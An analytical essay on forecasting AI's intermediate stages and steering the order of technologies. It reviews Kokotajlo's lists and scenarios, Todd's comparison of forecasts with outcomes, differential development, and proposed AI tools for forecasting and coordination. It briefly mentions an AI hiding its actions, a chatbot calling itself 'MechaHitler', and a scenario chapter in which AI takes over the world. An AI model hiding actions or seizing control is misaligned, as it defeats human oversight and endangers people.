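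People may find it hard to learn from steps that look harmless. Before the first atomic test, physicists calculated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere, because there was an obvious point after which it would be too late to check. A company that releases a slightly better AI model every few months has no such obvious deadline. Lessons from weaker systems may also be misleading, as Yudkowsky's example of an AI that hides its actions suggests.

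A slower path would probably also have more companies and governments close to the lead. Outsiders would then have a better chance of noticing a reckless project and stopping it, but there would also be more projects that could be reckless and more opportunities for a war between their owners. Forethought's researchers describe two ways years of rapid, AI-driven growth could end. Society might become richer, less corrupt and more willing to pay for safety, or it might have a growing unemployed class while small elites make the important decisions in secret.

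Extra time is least reassuring when the danger comes from people who already hold power. If surveillance improves steadily for twenty years before anyone builds a superintelligence, a dictator can use it to remove rivals, monitor the laboratories and choose who will control the superintelligence. If superintelligence arrived suddenly, the same dictator might be as unprepared as everyone else.

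## Whether the order of technologies can be foreseen and changed

An early technology may shape who holds power long afterwards, but planners can act on this only if they can foresee which technologies are coming or influence their order. People have been forecasting AI's intermediate stages for several years, long enough for others to check some of their predictions.

### Kokotajlo's list of possibilities

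Kokotajlo's 2020 list has 47 entries. He collected them by brainstorming, asking other people and reading sources such as Wikipedia's list of emerging technologies, and kept whatever seemed both plausible and relevant to AI safety or policy. He warned that he had spent little time on any one entry. The entries fall into six loose groups:

- inputs to AI, such as cheaper chips or a steep fall in the price of energy (8 entries)
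- technical tools, for instance for predicting events, persuading people or proving theorems (7)
- human effectiveness, which covers genetic engineering, new addictions and economic collapse (8)
- attitudes towards AGI among the public, investors and governments (5)
- precursors to AGI, including brain scanning and AGI that is weak, slow or expensive (8)
- shifts in the balance of power, such as better espionage, a large war or a world government (11)

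Kokotajlo and Asya Bergal also made a button that generates a random future. Users give the probability that each entry will happen before advanced AI arrives and in a way that matters strategically. The program then picks a set of events using those probabilities. Kokotajlo once found the results so crazy that he decided his own probabilities were too high.

The program treats the entries as independent, which Kokotajlo called a major limitation. If someone gives brain scanning and a good understanding of neurons a 20 per cent chance each, both appear in only 4 per cent of the generated futures. But the same research might well produce both, so the right figure could be close to 20 per cent. The basic version also leaves out the order of events. Kokotajlo's alternative was to generate only the next five years, revise every probability in light of what happened in them, and run the program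 again.

The table compares twelve of his possibilities with the state of the world in December 2026.

| Possibility | By December 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Code completion | AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories | Happened |
| Theorem provers | AI has solved famous open problems in mathematics | Happened |
| Prediction tools | AI matches the best human forecasters on standard questions | Happened |
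| Rush of investment | Spending on data centres shows up in American growth figures | Happened |
| More public attention | American candidates campaigned on AI | Happened |
| Automated research tools | AI agents do some safety research but choose projects less well than experts | Partly |
| Automation of labour | Companies hire fewer beginners in exposed jobs, with little sign of an effect on total employment | Partly |
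| Alignment warning shot | The chatbot on X called itself "MechaHitler", but its users soon came back | Partly |
| Understanding of neurons | A simulated roundworm crawls but cannot learn | Partly |
| Brain-machine interfaces | Implants restore lost speech and movement but don't enhance healthy people | Partly |
| Brain scanning | Researchers have mapped a fly's whole brain but only a cubic millimetre of a human one | Not yet for humans |
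| Persuasion tools | AI can persuade people in some settings, but nobody knows its political effect | Unclear |

Of the entries on Kokotajlo's list, those about software, investment and public attention changed fastest, while those about brains are further behind. Kokotajlo never said that everything on it would happen, and the list includes opposites, such as faster and slower progress in computer hardware, so no outcome could prove it wrong. It is useful mainly as a checklist for testing plans.

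Even when an entry came true, the details often differed from what he had described. He suggested that an impressive demonstration or a bad accident might draw attention to AI, but American voters in 2026 were angry about data centres and electricity bills. His entries on weak, expensive and slow AGI each describe a system with one overall level of ability, but the AI that arrived is far better at proving theorems than at choosing research projects.

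### A story about 2026, written in 2021

Kokotajlo's next attempt, *What 2026 looks like* (2021), made claims that could turn out to be false. He wrote an imaginary history of 2022, treated it as true while he wrote the history of 2023, and continued this way to 2026. He published the essay in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out.

In the story, excitement about chatbots becomes "insane" in 2023, when the largest models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train and earn that back within about a year. The excitement fades in 2024 because many products disappoint. By 2025 developers care less about making models bigger than about running them for longer, in "bureaucracies" of AI components that work together. AI assistants finally become useful in 2026. Investors become wildly enthusiastic about AI companies, but world economic growth does not speed up.

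Most of this happened. Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, went through the essay with Kokotajlo and called his predictions "frighteningly accurate". They also discussed his mistakes. He had expected the chip shortage to ease in 2024, because he overestimated how quickly companies could build chip factories. He had thought AI agents would emerge from training on games, especially Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, but developers mostly trained them on problems in mathematics, programming and web research. He had predicted that hundreds of millions of people would regularly talk to chatbots by 2026, but he now puts the number in the billions.

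He also got some dates wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* points out that the United States restricted chip exports to China in 2022, though he had predicted 2024, and that AI beat people at Diplomacy in 2022, though he had predicted 2025.

Kokotajlo's biggest mistake was about propaganda. In the story, companies and governments train AI to change people's opinions, and by 2026 the internet has split into four territories, run by the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Vladimir Putin. Kokotajlo told Collier that he had probably been wrong about this, but was very unsure how large the effect of AI propaganda had been. The effect is hard to measure because the people who run networks of fake accounts don't publish their results.

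His account of why he got some things right and others wrong helps show what people can foresee. He predicted the technology by repeatedly asking what the obvious next step would be. A model that predicts text well can become a chatbot, a chatbot can write notes to itself while working on a problem, and several such systems can check one another's work. Each stage needed the one before it, so the order was fairly predictable, though he thinks he was lucky with the exact years. His forecast about propaganda depended on a political trend. In 2021 many technology companies seemed to be using their moderation rules to favour the left, and he assumed they would soon use AI to do this better. The companies changed course, and some came to support Donald Trump.

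A detailed story is almost certain to contain mistakes. If it contains 20 independent claims and each has an 80 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is about 1 per cent. Kokotajlo still thinks the method is worth using alongside ordinary forecasts, because a forecaster who writes a story notices questions they would otherwise miss. While writing about 2026, he had to decide what chatbots would say when millions of people asked them whether they had feelings. He predicted that companies would first make chatbots deny it, but that this wouldn't last because users would find it boring. He now considers this prediction partly right.

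People can also agree about intermediate stages and still disagree about what follows them. In a later note on *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo explained that his unfinished chapter on 2027 had AI taking over the world. He thought many readers who expected AGI to be more than 20 years away had found the published part plausible without noticing what it implied. He thought the abilities he had described for 2026 were strong evidence that AI would soon speed up its own development.

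### Who misjudged AI's progress

One good essay could be luck. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts by several groups, and his own, with 18 months of actual progress. The general public underestimated AI the most, along with superforecasters, the people with the best records at predicting world events. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and the progress they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

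| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, higher than most) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks that involve AI, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
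| Annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic combined, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median AI researcher) | 2026 |

Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue, so he often forecast a rate halfway between the old and new ones. He also misread low test scores. Going from 2 to 4 per cent takes about as much progress as going from 10 to 20 per cent, so a small gain near the bottom can come just before a very large one.

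The first reason also makes the record look a little worse than it is. Anyone who failed to foresee the acceleration of 2024 would have forecast too low on nearly every measure of AI's ability, so the table partly counts the same mistake several times. If progress had slowed down instead, the same cautious forecasters might have looked right. Some bold forecasters did well. Todd reports that events have moved 70 to 90 per cent as fast as in *AI 2027*, which makes that scenario one of the most accurate forecasts, though slightly too fast.

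Forecasts of AI's effect on the whole economy did better. Todd and most others expected no large effect on output or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. But these forecasts mostly predicted little change, which is usually a safe prediction. Someone who forecasts 3 per cent growth every year will usually be about right, but will miss the year when growth changes sharply. Forecasts of particular social changes, such as Kokotajlo's forecast of a divided internet, have been less accurate than his forecasts of the technology.

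So forecasters have predicted the direction of AI's progress fairly well, but expected it to happen later than it did. They can also get the order wrong. In the December 2024 survey behind the last row of the table, researchers thought AI was about 30 years from solving a famous mathematical problem. AI did so within two years, before it had any clear effect on economic growth.

Some forecasts of intermediate stages are impossible to score. For *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018 about the tasks that humans are paid to do. The median respondent thought AI could feasibly do 21.5 per cent of these tasks at the time, 40 per cent by 2023 and 60 per cent by 2028. A straight line between the last two figures gives 52 per cent for 2026. The 5.7 per cent in Todd's table can't be used to check this forecast, because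 it measures use rather than feasibility.

### Changing the order on purpose

Attempts to give protective technology a head start are very old. Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* begins with the followers of Mo Zi, a philosopher in China's Warring States period. They tried to talk rulers out of attacking their neighbours, and they developed defensive methods and taught them to cities under attack, hoping to make conquest impractical. This did not work for long, since the state of Qin had conquered all its rivals by 221 BC.

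Bostrom proposed differential technological development in a 2002 paper on existential risks and returned to it in *Superintelligence*. He assumed that people would eventually develop most useful technologies whatever anyone did, so their order of arrival would be easier to change than the final result. In *Differential technology development preprint on the concept*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues introduced a 2022 paper on the more practical question of when and how people could change that order. They noted that the idea had been widely discussed, but only within a small community.

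A simple example shows why relative speed matters. Suppose that a dangerous technology arrives four years before the protection against it, and that each unprotected year carries a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe. The total risk is 1 − 0.98⁴, or 7.8 per cent. Bringing the protection forward by two years cuts the risk to 4 per cent. Bringing both technologies forward by two years changes nothing, because the gap between them is still four years. (The figures are invented.)

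The strategy therefore requires planners to know which technology will protect people, and that their efforts won't speed up the dangerous one just as much. They don't need accurate dates, which Todd's record suggests are hard to predict. Kokotajlo's record suggests that people can sometimes foresee the order of the steps.

Governments have stronger means of influencing the order than anyone else. Kokotajlo noted in 2020 that all the hardware relevant to AI research depended on a handful of locations, so one country, or a few working together, might be able to restrict the research by controlling the supply. With its 2022 export rules, the United States tried to use this kind of power to hold back a rival country, but slowing one country's AI can leave dangerous and protective uses arriving in the same order everywhere else.

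### The case for working on early changes

Vaintrob, Cotton-Barratt and Sourbut write in their Forethought article that people can help by trying to change which transformation comes first or by trying to make an early transformation turn out well.

The first approach is most useful if the future is not already settled. The three authors argue that a silent intelligence explosion would be especially dangerous because people would face superintelligence without any of the tools that earlier AI could have given them. If that path is fairly likely but not certain, speeding up other uses of AI that contribute little to superintelligence, such as systems for coordinating large groups, could help, though it would achieve nothing if the path is certain.

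The second approach rests partly on the point that only people who live before the first transformation can shape it. The authors also use this point to argue against betting on the sudden path. People who live before the first transformation can also predict it better than what comes later, so they are less likely to waste their work on a problem that never appears.

The forecasting record supports this last claim only in part. Kokotajlo's forecasts of the technology held up well for five years, but his forecasts about propaganda and chip supplies were wrong by 2024, three years after he wrote them. Even if early changes can be predicted more accurately than distant ones, the predictions may not be accurate enough to plan around. The argument about who can do the work is stronger because it does not depend on accurate forecasts.

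The authors caution that the earliest changes may be too small to deserve much attention, and that some later problems need work now. To study the likely order of transformations, they suggest asking what each one requires technically, whether anyone has a reason to fund it, how long people would take to adopt it, and whether one technology's existence would imply that another already exists. They think the answers would guide decisions at least as well as estimates of when AGI will arrive, which have had much more attention.

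### Tools for knowing and agreeing

The early change these authors most want to improve is in how people understand events and make decisions. Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) outlines 19 tools that near-term AI might make possible, in five groups:

- shared knowledge, including notes that add missing context to misleading pages anywhere on the internet, and records of how reliable each speaker has been
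- personal decisions, such as an assistant that warns users when they are about to do something they may regret
- strategic awareness, meaning forecasts, scenarios and analysis of public information
- coordination, such as AI negotiators that look for a bargain using each side's confidential information
- assurance and privacy, such as systems that check whether people are keeping an agreement without revealing their secrets

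Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) on strategic awareness describes how three of the tools might work. A forecasting service would turn a vague question into several precise ones, search for similar past cases and current information, estimate the probabilities, and explain them in terms that suit the user. A scenario planner would simulate the people and organisations involved in a decision, with another AI judging the results of their actions. It would run the same situation hundreds of times to find the choices that matter most. The third tool would use public records to explain what someone in the news might be trying to achieve.

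Forecasting is the easiest of these to improve. Questions about next month have definite answers, so developers can score a system and train it on the results. Nobody can check a scenario about 2030 until 2030, and a coherent scenario may still be wrong about how the world works. Developers could test a planner on past events, but they would have to make sure the AI had no information about the outcomes.

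The forecasting service already exists in a basic form. In September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a forecasting competition, for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a trial of a system from the startup FutureSearch. Asked how likely colds and similar infections in the United States were to halve by 2040, the system gave a probability of 7 per cent after about five minutes, citing the large number of viruses involved and the difficulty of getting people to use preventive treatments.

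Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not forecast meaningfully better than trained teams of people, and these results do not yet prove them wrong. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), a human forecaster considers AI close to human performance but compares recent tournaments to exhibition matches. He thinks the harder problem may be working out how to use forecasts in decisions.

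Planning the order of technologies requires conditional forecasts, which estimate what will happen if something else happens first, for example how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional forecasts among the things researchers still need to test. A planner would want to know whether funding a protective technology would make it arrive before a dangerous one. If the funder goes ahead, nobody will see what would have happened without the funding, so it is hard to score the forecast or to train an AI to make better ones.

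The other tools are less advanced. In comments on Forethought's newsletter, one of the people behind the sketches said that several projects from a 2025 fellowship were continuing, some with support from the foundation FLF. They gave Deep Future as an example of work on scenario planning. A reader worried that even if the underlying AI were perfectly fair, half of the public would think it favoured the left and the other half the right. The reader proposed building a separate model with completely public training data. That might satisfy experts who can inspect the data, but most users would still have to trust someone else's assessment.

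### Whether such tools would help

One objection is that tools for better thinking also help people build dangerous AI. Kokotajlo listed this risk in 2020, writing that prediction tools could improve the management of research projects and help investors see when AGI was within reach. Suppose that, in the earlier example, a tool brings protection forward by two years but the dangerous technology forward by three. The gap grows from four years to five, and the risk rises from 7.8 to 9.6 per cent. Tools that help people verify an agreement or settle a dispute seem less likely to have this effect than tools that help a laboratory choose its next experiment. But the same forecasting system could do both, and its makers can't easily control which one customers use it for.

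The tools might also favour whoever gets them first. Forethought calls its own proposals "double-edged swords" and expects governments and companies to be the main users at first. If more computing power always improves forecasts, rich users could outmanoeuvre everyone else and become richer still. Private information adds to their advantage, and the British startup Mantic already gives its AI paywalled data that the main public models can't easily reach. Coordination tools might similarly help a small group quickly reach agreements that cheat outsiders. In a comment on Lizka Vaintrob's post, Sourbut replied that the outsiders would have a strong reason to organise against such a deal, but only if they anticipated it.

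A third objection is that companies will build the tools anyway. For forecasting, this is largely true. One developer at the startup Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million on a prediction market in seven months, so developers already have a financial incentive to improve forecasts. Alexander estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind the specialised forecasting systems. A donor who paid for another specialised system might therefore bring good forecasts to the public only a few months earlier.

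The objection is weaker for tools whose benefits spread to people who don't pay for them. A neutral record of which public figures have been reliable would help voters, but the people with the most money to spend on it might not want it to exist. Even in forecasting, companies may not provide what the public needs. A trader profits from a prediction only while other traders don't know it, so a company that makes money by betting has a reason to keep its best forecasts private. Donors could do more good by paying to make forecasts public and test their accuracy than by funding another system to beat the market.
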